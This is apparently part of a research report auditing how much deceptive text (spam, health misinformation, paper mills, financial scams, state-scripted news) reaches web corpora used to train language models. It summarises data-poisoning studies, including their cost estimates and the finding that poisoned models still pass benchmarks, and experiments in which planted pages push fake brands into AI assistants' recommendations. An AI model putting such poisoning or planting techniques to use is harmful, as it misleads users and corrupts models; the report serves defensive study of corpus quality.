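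Comparisons between models need similar care. Polluted phrases made up 1% of the long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models, 0.17% in DeepSeek's and none in GPT-4's. Alibaba's team built its vocabulary by adding common Chinese words to an existing one, so Qwen's low figure may reflect that choice more than a clean corpus. Later models may also reuse an earlier model's vocabulary. GPT-5 still used GPT-4o's in August 2025, so its vocabulary is not evidence of what its newer training data contained.

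Gambling spam also appears in languages other than Chinese. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which lists frequent phrases in a large multilingual corpus, reports 33 million occurrences of "slot online" in the Indonesian text and 13 million of "online casino" in the Dutch. But a phrase can be common without being spam if somebody publishes a lot, which may be why "Jehovah" is among the frequent phrases in Ewe, a West African language.

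### Why harmful text is a poor guide to deception

Audits of harmful content cover more subjects, and some use large random samples. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They distinguished toxic pages, which promote something harmful, from topical ones, which discuss it neutrally. A page recommending extreme dieting is toxic, for example, while a clinic's page about eating disorders is topical.

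| Share of pages that are toxic | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

These categories overlap only partly with deception. A pornographic website may be what it appears to be, and a guide to hacking may be accurate. But a polite review recommending a worthless fund harms readers and fits none of the categories well. Ideological harm comes closest because it includes health disinformation and pseudoscience, but it also includes political radicalisation and writing by people who believe what they say.

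Ideological harm is also more common in the two filtered corpora than in Common Crawl, while sexual content is less common. This fits the prediction that filters remove crude spam and keep fluent deception, but much of the increase in ideological harm could be false alarms. Neutral discussion of the same ideas is about three times as common in FineWeb (2.1% of pages) as in Common Crawl (0.7%), probably because the filters keep more news, and Mendu and colleagues found that their tools often misclassify reporting as promotion. In their test, the labelling method also missed 43% of the pages with ideological harm, compared with 13% for sexual content.

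Searching for known falsehoods has a similar problem, because the results include pages that reject them. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built an index that can search hundreds of gigabytes of FineWeb text within seconds. Of the nine results they print for "vaccines cause autism", only two clearly argue for the claim and at least four reject it. One result is an Associated Press report on a court case, republished by the conspiracy website Infowars, so judging pages by their source can also misclassify them. Such an index is useful for finding examples, but counting its hits does not measure the corruption rate.

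Searches are more reliable when the auditor knows which pages to look for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in two crawls, and the researchers found one of them among the 443 million FineWeb documents from the same crawls. A random sample of a practical size would have missed it. Auditors could use the same approach to measure how much of a known spam network survives filtering, but not to find networks that nobody has identified.

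### The nearest thing to a ranking

The best starting point for a ranking by topic is probably the corpus that Wettig and colleagues released. It contains 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text, with every document labeled by topic and by format, such as news article or tutorial. One of the 24 formats is "Spam / Ads", which makes up 2.2% of the corpus. Wettig and colleagues' website shows how each topic's text divides among the formats.

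Anyone could use these labels to rank the topics by spam in about a day. But the spam format covers pages that are mainly spam, keyword stuffing or short advertisements, along with pages that have no apparent purpose. It would include an honest shop's advertisement and miss an article credited to an invented doctor, which the classifier would probably label as a blog post or a knowledge article. The ranking would therefore place subjects with crude spam too high. The classifier is also less accurate for formats than for topics, and agrees with the large model on only 80.5% of pages in its worst format. Labelling a few hundred pages by hand in each topic, including pages from the other 23 formats, would show how much deception the spam label misses.

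## Health: cures, supplements and paid-for research

Health has better labelled data than most domains on the scorecard because doctors and search researchers have long wanted to know how often medical advice on the web is bad. The labels mostly record whether a page was right, and rarely why somebody wrote it. They are still enough to test part of the forecast, which ranked health third of seven domains in unfiltered crawls and first in a finished corpus.

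### Who gains from false health text

Unlicensed pharmacies mainly need visitors to reach a shop, so their pages can contain very little medical information. Supplement sellers and clinics offering unproven treatments must first convince customers that the product works, which gives them a reason to write long, fluent pages full of claims. Websites funded by advertising don't need to sell a cure, because a frightening article about vaccines can earn money whether or not it is true.

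Many other people spread false health claims in good faith and without being paid, including worried parents, patients who felt better after a treatment and campaigners who believe what they write. Some false claims even go against the seller's wishes. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and colleagues give the example of rubbing WD-40, a lubricating oil, on arthritic joints, and cite a page on WD-40's own website as evidence that people shouldn't do this.

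Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, provide the most direct evidence on what reaches a corpus. They searched Dolma, C4 and the similar corpus RedPajama for 12 disputed medical claims. For each claim, they took up to 100 documents in which two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared close together, and used GPT-4o to classify each as supporting or rejecting the claim. The supporting documents in Dolma came mostly from commercial health websites, personal blogs and news articles, so the sources included both sellers and people with nothing to sell.

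The table sorts the 12 claims by whether they promote a treatment that somebody could sell. Each percentage is the share of Dolma documents that support the claim, out of those that either support or oppose it.

| Promotes a treatment | Support | Warns of a danger | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets for arthritis | 66% | Fluoride and cancer | 61% |
| Gerson diet for cancer | 52% | Antiperspirant and breast cancer | 43% |
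| Ivermectin for COVID | 30% | Vaccines and autism | 31% |
| Chelation for autism | 23% | Masks and low oxygen | 29% |
| Chelation for cancer | 20% | 5G and COVID | 13% |
| MMS (a bleach) for autism | 6% | Microchips in vaccines | 4% |

If profit were the main cause of false health text, the treatments should have clearly more support than the scares. Average support is 33% for the treatments and 30% for the scares, a difference far too small to mean anything with 12 claims and such small samples. The scares have more supporting documents, about 61,000 compared with 36,000 for the treatments, mainly because the vaccine and autism claim alone has 46,000.

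This is weak evidence against profit as a predictor. Scares can also make money, for example for people who sell water filters. More importantly, Jia and colleagues chose well-known claims, which attract people who rebut them. If a claim is about an obscure supplement, there may be nobody rebutting it, and nearly every page that mentions it could support it.

### Searching C4 for treatments

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares search systems by setting them all the same task. In 2021 and 2022, its Health Misinformation Track used an uncleaned version of C4 with over a billion English pages from April 2019. This is close to what corpus builders start with.

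Each year the organisers wrote 50 medical questions, such as whether to put ice on a burn, and took the answers from sources they considered credible. For half the questions, the answer was that the treatment doesn't help. Assessors read pages the search systems had ranked highly and recorded whether each one supported the treatment. A page counted as harmful if it supported a treatment that doesn't work or discouraged one that does. Helpful pages were mostly those that agreed with the organisers' answer, though useful pages that took no side also earned some credit.

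Clarke, Maistro and Smucker's *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* scores the systems by compatibility, which measures how closely a system's list of results resembles an ideal list. The calculation finds the share of pages the two lists have in common at every depth (the top result, the top two, the top three and so on), then averages these shares, giving the most weight to the top. If the ideal list starts with pages A, B and C, and a system returns A, X and B, the overlap is complete at the first place, one half after two places and two thirds after three. Lists with nothing in common score 0.

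Every system gets two scores. The helpful score measures how closely its results match a list of the helpful pages, ranked best first, and the harmful score measures how closely they match a list of the harmful pages, ranked worst first. A good system has a high helpful score and a low harmful one. The table gives both scores for plain keyword search, which does not assess whether a page is right.

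| Keyword search using | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Short query, 2021 | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Full question, 2021 | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| Short query, 2022 | 0.169 | 0.140 |
| Full question, 2022 | 0.199 | 0.149 |

The short queries from 2021 were the only ones that returned harmful pages more readily than helpful ones. Phrasing that year's queries as questions, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" instead of "put ice on a burn", reversed the result. The corpus was the same in both years, so the improvement in 2022 must come from the new questions and from changes in how assessors graded the pages.

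A compatibility score of 0.144 doesn't mean that 14.4% of health pages are harmful. The organisers picked the questions to test search systems, and half of those questions concern treatments that don't work. Most health pages are about less doubtful matters. The organisers also left out questions for which the assessors found no harmful pages (3 of the 35 judged in 2021 and 8 of 45 in 2022). Counting these as zeros would lower the harmful scores for short queries from 0.144 to 0.132 in 2021 and from 0.140 to 0.115 in 2022.

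The labels also don't record whether false information was deliberate. Assessors graded each page's credibility in 2021, and their instructions (TREC, 2021) touch on motive by warning that a marketing page may be a scam. But the instructions place personal blogs and forum posts at the same low end of the scale, so a seller's invented cure and a patient's sincere mistake could receive identical labels. An auditor could build on this work with little extra work by taking the pages graded both harmful and low in credibility and labelling them for signs of intent.

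A 2021 result suggests that choosing good websites may not be enough to solve the problem. A University of Waterloo team ran the same keyword search on a smaller collection, selected to contain credible health pages. The helpful score rose from 0.122 to 0.164, but the harmful score fell only from 0.144 to 0.123. Either the collection still included many poor pages, or pages that seem credible often give wrong advice.

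Online health information looks more reliable when it is judged sentence by sentence. For *Active Annotation in Evaluating the Credibility of Web-Based Medical Information*, medical experts labelled 10,649 sentences from online articles on subjects chosen for being controversial. Credible sentences outnumbered non-credible ones by at least two to one in every subject.

### A small dose of planted misinformation

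Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University tested how deliberately corrupted medical text could affect a model. Their study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used the Pile, a dataset that includes open web pages and research from PubMed, an index of medical literature. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. These topics appear over 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

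The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the text on a chosen field in copies of the Pile, and trained models on the results. The models gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the researchers then tried a much smaller amount, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful output rose by 4.8%. Carew, who reviewed the study for doctors, gives a p-value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 26. The result for the smallest amount is therefore fairly weak evidence, and it comes from a single corpus.

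A comparison with Dolma suggests that ordinary web text can contain as high a density of false documents on a popular subject as this attack used. The version that Jia and colleagues searched has 2.3 trillion tokens and 46,000 documents linking vaccines to autism, or 2,000 per 100 billion tokens, the same density as the planted articles. The two cases aren't equivalent, because the planted articles were written to misinform, while a web page may mention autism in one sentence. Dolma also contains about twice as many documents that reject the link.

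Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under $100 to generate. This assumes that every article reaches the corpus. If only 4% did, roughly the rate Graf and colleagues found for comments on pages that have them, the attacker would need a million articles. These would cost up to $2,500 to generate, plus the cost of hosting, which a supplement company could easily afford.

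The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that the researchers tried. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on a false statement about the spleen and a copy trained on the true one. Their scores on a broad test of 14,042 questions differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Both scored about eight points below the original model because the extra training made them forget things. Anyone who compared the misinformed model only with the original would have wrongly blamed the drop on the false statement.

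Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It flags statements that the graph doesn't support. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that the program caught 91.9% of harmful content. Figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) imply that about one in five of its flags was a false alarm. That proportion would be higher in normal use, where harmful answers are presumably rarer than in the test.

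A corpus builder could try the same check on health documents before training. The check would work poorly on pages that mention a false cure to reject it, and it can't be more reliable than the research behind the graph.

### Paper mills

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate research articles and sell authorship to people who need publications. Ivan Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers. He told Sami, in *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, that bad behaviour is unsurprising when someone's whole career depends on how often they publish and are cited.

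The money paid for fake research does not appear in click prices or affiliate commissions. A fabricated paper about a gene in liver tumours is meant to deceive editors and employers, and it carries no advertisements and sells nothing to patients. An incentive score based on consumer sales would therefore wrongly rate such a subject as safe from corruption.

The papers also enter a corpus through a source that its builders trust, and they imitate the formal style of genuine research. Research papers strongly influence what models learn about medicine. Jia and colleagues found that they were the largest source of explanations for clinical abbreviations in Dolma.

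The newest counts mostly concern cancer research. *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (Lacsina, July 2026) reports on a screening tool that looks for signs linked to paper mills. The share of cancer papers with such signs rose from about one in 100 in the early 2000s to nearly one in six by 2022, according to *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research* (Lagidze, 2026). These papers are only suspected of being fake, and some will be genuine.

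A study published in October 2026 examined citations instead. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) explains that the suspect articles had unusually many citations but few readers. *कैंसर रिसर्च में फर्जीवाड़ा* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Jagran, reports that over 4,000 of 33,159 cancer papers, or about 12%, showed clear signs of fake citations. Its headline goes too far in calling the papers themselves fake, since researchers can also buy citations for a real study. Fake citations work much like link farms, and a corpus builder who used citation counts to pick the best papers would be open to the same manipulation as an early search engine.

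Confirmed cases are far fewer. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted 119 papers in October, more than a year after its publisher stopped accepting new submissions, during an investigation into suspected paper-mill activity and other problems. Retractions therefore undercount cases, while screening tools may overcount them. Retractions also come too late for a corpus that already contains the papers, but a builder can check Retraction Watch's public database and remove known cases before the next training run.

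Honest authors then repeat claims from the fabricated papers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis which found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents often cite the nearly 2,000 papers connected to one suspected mill. A corruption rate based on documents would miss this effect, because the people who wrote the guidelines weren't trying to deceive anyone.

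Even so, paper mills could noticeably raise the rate for health. If research papers made up 10% of a corpus's health documents and one in ten of them was fabricated, the fabricated papers would add one percentage point to the rate. They would add more if the rate were measured by tokens, because papers are long.

### Is health as corrupt as its incentives suggest?

Search engines take more care over health than over most subjects. In its guidelines, Google asks the people who rate its results to consider a page's expertise, authority and trustworthiness. The TREC instructions take these criteria from Google, along with its example of a website that meets all three, the US Centers for Disease Control. This care may partly explain why Moore and colleagues found fewer ad-filled websites for trending health terms than for science or news, but cloaked pages still appeared in drug searches.

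However, Common Crawl can collect pages that search engines demote. Better ranking protects a corpus only indirectly, by making deceptive pages less profitable so that people write fewer of them. Keyword search on C4 gives an idea of what readers would find without such ranking.

Regulators can fine a clinic or close a pharmacy, but they have much less power over a blogger who sells nothing. In research, an index can demote a journal by delisting it. Clarivate, whose index many institutions use to judge journals, dropped *Bioengineered* in May 2025. Papers in an unlisted journal are worth less to the people who buy them.

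The other protection is the amount of honest text. Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) extracted 11.5 million medical documents from a deduplicated version of RedPajama for *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*. Jia and colleagues estimated that about 35,000 documents in the full RedPajama supported any of their 12 disputed claims. That is equivalent to 0.3% of the medical documents, and the true share is probably lower because the 35,000 include duplicates. Medicine has many more than 12 false claims, but these are among the most famous.

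Felipe and colleagues also had a language model grade every document, and 62% received top marks for safety. This figure doesn't measure corruption either. The classifier they used to find medical documents was trained on trusted sources, so it may have missed pages written by quacks. Three clinicians who checked 60 documents also agreed with the model less clearly on safety than on medical relevance.

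Health as a whole is therefore probably less corrupted than one would expect from the money in it, and there is no good evidence yet that it is the most corrupted domain in a finished corpus. But corruption varies widely within health. Two thirds of the Dolma documents that take a side on magnets for arthritis support them, and up to one in six recent cancer papers may come from a paper mill, while a page about treating a burn is more likely to be out of date than corrupted. An audit would be more informative if it measured unproven cures, supplements and cancer research separately instead of giving health a single rate.

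## Finance: scams, affiliate reviews and planted recommendations

The scorecard ranks finance only fourth of seven domains, even though its clicks are expensive. Nobody has built a finance equivalent of TREC's labelled health pages, so there is much better evidence on how financial deception works than on how much of it enters a corpus.

### Four ways to make money

Scammers run fraudulent investment websites and keep the money people deposit. Share promoters buy stock in a small company, publish articles praising it, and sell once their readers have pushed up the price. Lead sellers write guides to loans or insurance, collect readers' contact details through a form, and sell them to lenders and insurers. Affiliate reviewers rank credit cards or trading apps and earn a commission when a reader opens an account.

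Lead selling and affiliate reviewing are legal, and many people do them honestly. They become deceptive when the writer hides or distorts what readers need to know to choose well.

| Type | Text it leaves on the web | How long the text stays up |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and cryptocurrency fraud | Invented returns, customers and certificates | Days to months |
| Share promotion | Articles and posts praising a small company | Probably years |
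| Lead selling | Guides that end in a form | Probably years |
| Affiliate reviews | "Best of" lists and comparisons | Probably years, with updates |

Researchers seem to have measured lifetimes only for scam websites. The other entries are guesses based on incentives. A share promoter gains nothing by deleting old articles after selling the stock, and a review can keep earning commissions as long as people find it.

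### Scam pages disappear, reviews stay

*The Poorest Man in Babylon* (Muzammil, Pitumpe and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds websites running cryptocurrency investment scams by monitoring the public logs of new website security certificates. It found 43,572 such sites in the first eight months of 2024. A typical site has a professional design, fake customer reviews, a counterfeit business certificate and several investment plans that promise impossible returns. Language models made the final classification of each site and were correct about 88% of the time in a test, so the count includes some mistakes.

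Common Crawl would miss part of this text even if it visited every website. It doesn't run scripts, which some of the scams use to display fake notifications, such as one announcing that "Dustin from Anaheim" had just earned $41,851. Payment instructions usually appear only after a visitor creates an account. The home pages are easier to collect, but 40% closely resembled at least one other in design. If their wording is equally similar, a corpus builder would delete many of them as near copies.

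Estimates of how long these websites last depend on how researchers measure it. Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive*, used records of the websites that a security company's customers visited in 2023. The median time between the first and last visit was one day for both financial and cryptocurrency scams, but a minority lasted much longer, which raised the averages to 32 and 26 days respectively. The median for fake shops was 15 days.

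However, a website can stay online after its last victim has left. Muzammil and colleagues checked the websites in their study every day, and almost half were still running the scam when the research ended. Another 2025 study, *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, gives a median lifetime of 118 days for websites used in text-message scams of all kinds.

Suppose a crawler tries every website it knows about once a month, on a random day. It has about a 1 in 30 chance of catching a website that is online for one day. It tries a website that lasts 118 days about four times, and a review that stays up for five years 60 times. If the review never changes, removing duplicates reduces the 60 captures to one, but the review is still almost certain to be in the collection.

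The crawler also has to find a site's address. Kotzias and colleagues found that 59% of the ads that led people to scam websites were on social media, most of which Common Crawl doesn't cover. Affiliate reviewers usually want search traffic, so they have a reason to get links from other websites, and those links also help crawlers find their pages.

### Why losses don't measure pages

Fraud losses show that the incentive is strong. Americans reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official quoted in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* attributed about half of the losses to investment scams.

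The FBI reports that investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as the next most costly type of crime. Cryptocurrency investment scams accounted for $7.2 billion, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud*. The FBI and FTC totals shouldn't be added together because the FTC's database includes reports from other government bodies. Real losses are higher than either total, since many victims never report them.

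But much of this fraud leaves no text on the public web. According to PYMNTS, social media was the contact method with the largest losses, and the FTC's *Data Spotlight* (2026) reports that losses to social media scams were eight times their 2020 level.

A few large losses can also dominate the total. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* links the increase partly to more people reporting losses of at least $100,000. One $100,000 loss adds as much to the total as 2,000 losses of $50 on bad share tips, but the share tips are more likely to have been read on a web page.

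Figures for 2023 show that investment scams caused much larger losses than shopping scams but had far fewer websites. Kotzias and colleagues cite FTC losses of $4.46 billion for investment scams and $392 million for shopping scams. Yet they found 288,224 shopping scam websites and only 12,820 for financial and cryptocurrency scams combined. Most of the fake shops came from a detector designed to find them, but excluding its results still leaves 30,022, more than twice the financial and cryptocurrency total. Ranking the two subjects by losses therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by number of websites.

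Individual websites also receive surprisingly little money. Muzammil and colleagues found payment addresses on 2,923 of the scam websites and traced $2.04 million in Bitcoin and Ethereum to them, or about $700 per website. At that rate, all 43,572 websites would have received about $30 million. The researchers also give an estimate of over $100 million, but both figures are far below the FBI's $7.2 billion. The comparison is rough because the periods and currencies differ, but it suggests that most of the losses come from a few very successful websites or from scams that this method can't detect.

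### Slanted but true

The most common deception in finance is probably text that misleads without making false statements. It is easy to write, hard to prosecute and useful to anyone who earns a commission.

A hypothetical website lists the "five best savings accounts", and each of the five banks pays it $50 for every new customer. The review accurately describes the top account, which pays 4.2% interest, charges no fees and takes ten minutes to open, but it leaves out a bank that pays 4.8% and offers no commission. A reader who saves $20,000 in the top account earns $840 a year instead of the $960 they would earn at the omitted bank.

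A fact-checker could go through this page and find nothing wrong except perhaps the word "best", which is an opinion. A program like the one Alber and colleagues used for medical answers would also miss the deception, because it too checks only the statements that are present. To detect the deception, somebody would need to know what every bank offered on the day of the review and which banks paid for customers. The interest rates take time to find, and the commissions are often private.

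Even then, the page is deceptive only if the writer left out the better account on purpose. The writer may never have heard of it, or may have told readers that the list covers only banks that pay. Text extraction can remove such a notice if it is in a side column or at the foot of the page, which would make an honest page look deceptive. It usually removes the affiliate links too, which would hide a dishonest writer's financial motive.

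The choice of labelling rule could therefore matter more than the number of scams. Suppose a sample of 1,000 finance pages contains 10 investment scams and 150 rankings written for commission. The corruption rate is 1% if only the scams count and 16% if the rankings count too. The right figure is somewhere in between, depending on how many reviewers meant to mislead their readers.

### Fake brands in AI recommendations

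GEO vendors now sell a similar service for AI systems. On 15 March 2026, a consumer rights programme on China's state broadcaster exposed vendors who could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of popular Chinese AI assistants within hours by posting fake reviews online.

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested how easily planted recommendations get into models' answers, without posting anything on the web. They chose 225 real products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants, and wrote a shopping question for each. They then searched the web for each question and saved ten of the top results. In the saved copies, they replaced the main brand with an invented one but kept the web address, the ranking and the rest of the text. They gave these pages to 12 models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and counted how often the answers recommended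 the invented brand.

Altering the first three pages fooled models in 42.7% of cases on average, with a range from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most easily fooled model. Altering only the first page fooled models in 2% to 27% of cases, and altering a single page further down the list fooled them in 1% to 4%. When no pages were altered, no model recommended an invented brand.

Vendors could also post most easily on the sites that ranked first. In at least 52% of the searches, the first result came from a forum, blog platform or similar website where anyone with an account can post, about twice the share at any other rank.

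Models were fooled most often in categories where they had little firm knowledge. The average rate was 82% for restaurants and 60% for supplements, but 23% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen also asked six of the models for recommendations without giving them any pages. The less these models agreed on real brands in a category, the more often the invented brand succeeded there.

Obvious defences worked badly. Telling models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands raised the average rate by 10.5 percentage points, apparently because it drew their attention to the invented name. Accepting only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages removed 90% of the fakes, but also more than half of the genuine recommendations.

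These rates apply only to planted pages that reach the top of the results, and many never do. The altered pages kept the persuasive detail of genuine reviews, but when Luo and Chen replaced the whole text with an invented review, it fooled models even more often. None of the products was financial. If the same pattern holds in finance, a vendor would find it much easier to plant a recommendation for an unknown broker or a new cryptocurrency than for a rival to a household-name bank.

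Vendors seem to promote mostly ordinary things. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network of accounts through which vendors publish paid articles on Chinese content platforms. About 96% of the articles in its niche categories promoted ordinary consumer goods and services, whereas search spam commonly promotes illicit products. The "best of" review is becoming a way to persuade machines as well as people. On the network's main accounts on Bilibili, a video and article platform, ranked lists grew from 16% of the paid articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

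### When the same pages would matter in training

Luo and Chen's experiment concerns pages that a model looks up while answering a question. These pages don't change the model itself, so the fake recommendation can disappear as soon as the page does.

The same pages would matter in training only if a crawler collected them before the platform deleted them. They would then have to survive filtering and deduplication, which would hurt a vendor who posts the same article from 50 accounts. Enough of the remaining pages would have to mention the brand for the model to learn it, because no page in a corpus has the advantage of being the first search result. The brand would also have to be on sale when the model came out, usually months later. A vendor who promises results within hours has little reason to plan for this, but the pages could enter a corpus anyway.

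If they did, they could also make the lookup problem worse. In one defence, Luo and Chen accepted a brand only if the model could also name it without searching. This removed 95% of the fakes but also most genuine recommendations, and it would fail against a brand that the model had already learned from planted pages.

Some evidence suggests that financial scams have reached models through training. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy cryptocurrency on the trading platform pump.fun. The platform had no official service for such programs, and ChatGPT supplied the address of a fake one. The user ran the program, which sent his wallet's private key to the scammers, and lost about $2,500. The scammers had spread instructions for using their fake service across GitHub, Medium, Stack Exchange and other websites that programmers trust.

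Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Scam2Prompt* whether this was an isolated case. They had models turn the text of known scam pages into ordinary-looking programming requests, then gave these requests to four models without web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained an address that security services flagged as malicious. They then tried 1,377 requests that had produced malicious addresses from all four models on seven newer models, which produced malicious addresses at rates of 12.9% to 47.3%. About a quarter of these requests mentioned a scam website by name, but excluding those requests hardly changes the result.

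Neither set of figures measures how often ordinary users receive scam addresses, because the researchers built the requests from scam pages and then selected the ones that worked best. They also inferred from the models' output that the training data was contaminated, without examining a corpus. Some matches could be coincidences, since scammers choose official-sounding addresses and a model that invents a plausible address may produce one that a scammer has already registered.

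### Looking for financial deception in a corpus

No audit of deceptive finance pages is available. The closest figure is for a Slovak content farm that Šuppa and colleagues found, which made up 5.3% of the documents in their corpus. Its website names were mostly built from phrases about money, such as the Slovak for "how to get rich", "taxes" and "buy gold". Much stricter language and duplication filters would still have let through 86.6% of the farm's documents.

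This shows that spammers interested in finance can get a huge amount of text into a finished corpus. But the pages were mostly incoherent mixtures of financial definitions, news and unrelated questions, so they contained few clear claims that could mislead an investor. A topic classifier might not label most of them as finance.

Filters change how much financial text remains. Wettig and colleagues found that finance and business made up 7.5% of their corpus. A filter that favours educational pages would cut that share to 3.7% and raise health's from 6.5% to 14.3%. A filter from DCLM, another open corpus project, would cut finance and business to 5.9%. These figures don't show whether the filters remove deceptive pages at a higher rate than honest ones. An educational filter may well discard a bank's fee list and keep a well-written guide whose author earns a commission.

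If money is the guide, the prediction of corruption is therefore strongest for finance, but the evidence is weakest, mainly because financial pages are so hard to label. Many claims are forecasts, such as a promoter's claim that a share will double, which nobody can check when it is published. Other claims are true for only a few weeks, so a labeller who checks a 2021 savings rate against today's would mistake an old page for a false one. In health, a labeller can often ask whether a treatment works, but whether a loan is a good choice depends on the borrower and the alternatives available.

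Labellers are also less likely to reject junk pages when the text is fluent. Partway through their study, Šuppa and colleagues added a rule that a readable page is still junk if it exists only to place links, keywords or advertising. Even so, their labeller rejected only 1 of 14 pages from a group of smoothly translated articles, mostly on health, that appeared across hundreds of apparently hijacked websites. The labeller couldn't see the web addresses, which were the main sign that something was wrong.

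An audit of finance would therefore need labellers who know the market and can see when each page was written. It should record false statements, hidden payments and misleading omissions separately. Otherwise, a low corruption rate could just mean that the labellers had counted investment scams and missed the savings reviews.

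## Politics: deception without a profit motive

A government that pays for misleading articles usually earns nothing from their readers, so politics is a good test of whether profit predicts corruption. Politics ranked fifth of seven domains on the scorecard.

Political deception is in one respect easier to trace than affiliate reviews, because researchers can list the outlets a state controls. In China, they have even identified articles that newspapers printed from government scripts. As a result, the evidence on what reaches a corpus is much better for politics than for finance.

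### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

The Publicity Department of China's Communist Party scripts some of the news that Chinese newspapers print. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the wording of state-coordinated media in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a cleaned multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. The paper uses "state-coordinated media" for a collection of 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

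To compare two documents, they split each into overlapping sequences of five words and counted the sequences in common. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is:

*similarity = sequences in common ÷ √(sequences in one document × sequences in the other)*

A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Suppose an official article has 400 sequences and a web page that reprints part of it has 900. The square root of 400 × 900 is 600, so the two match if they share at least 0.2 × 600 = 120 sequences, or 30% of the article. The threshold is low because web pages also contain menus and advertisements.

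Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Documents mentioning football or the weather matched at about this rate. Those mentioning political leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

The matches outnumber the corpus's pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio is a little unfair because it compares text copied anywhere on the web with the pages of a single website. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they found state-coordinated text to be 12 times as common as copied Wikipedia text. Many corpus builders also add Wikipedia separately, which would lower the ratio further.

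Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so blocking those websites would leave most of the documents in the data. To find reposted copies of an article, a dataset builder has to search for its wording.

The 1.64% is not a corruption rate, because a scripted report on a party meeting may be accurate in every detail, and someone who reposts it may sincerely agree with it. Some of this text is deceptive because it also appeared in commercial newspapers, whose readers had no way of knowing that the government had written it. A savings review that hides its commissions misleads readers in the same way. However, the researchers could trace only some of the ways the Chinese state shapes the news, so the true amount of state-influenced text is probably higher.

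### From the corpus to the answers

AI companies keep their training data secret, so finding this text in an open corpus doesn't prove that commercial models learned from it. Waight and colleagues therefore picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated media and gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models had almost certainly seen the phrases in training. But the researchers chose phrases that models were likely to memorise, so the test doesn't measure how much state-coordinated text the companies used.

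The researchers changed what a model was trained on in only one of their six studies. They started with Llama 2, an openly available Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on different Chinese documents. One copy received scripted news, another unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third ordinary web pages. They then asked each copy 144 political questions in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra training.

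After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time, compared with about half if the training had no effect. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The model without extra training answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democratic country.

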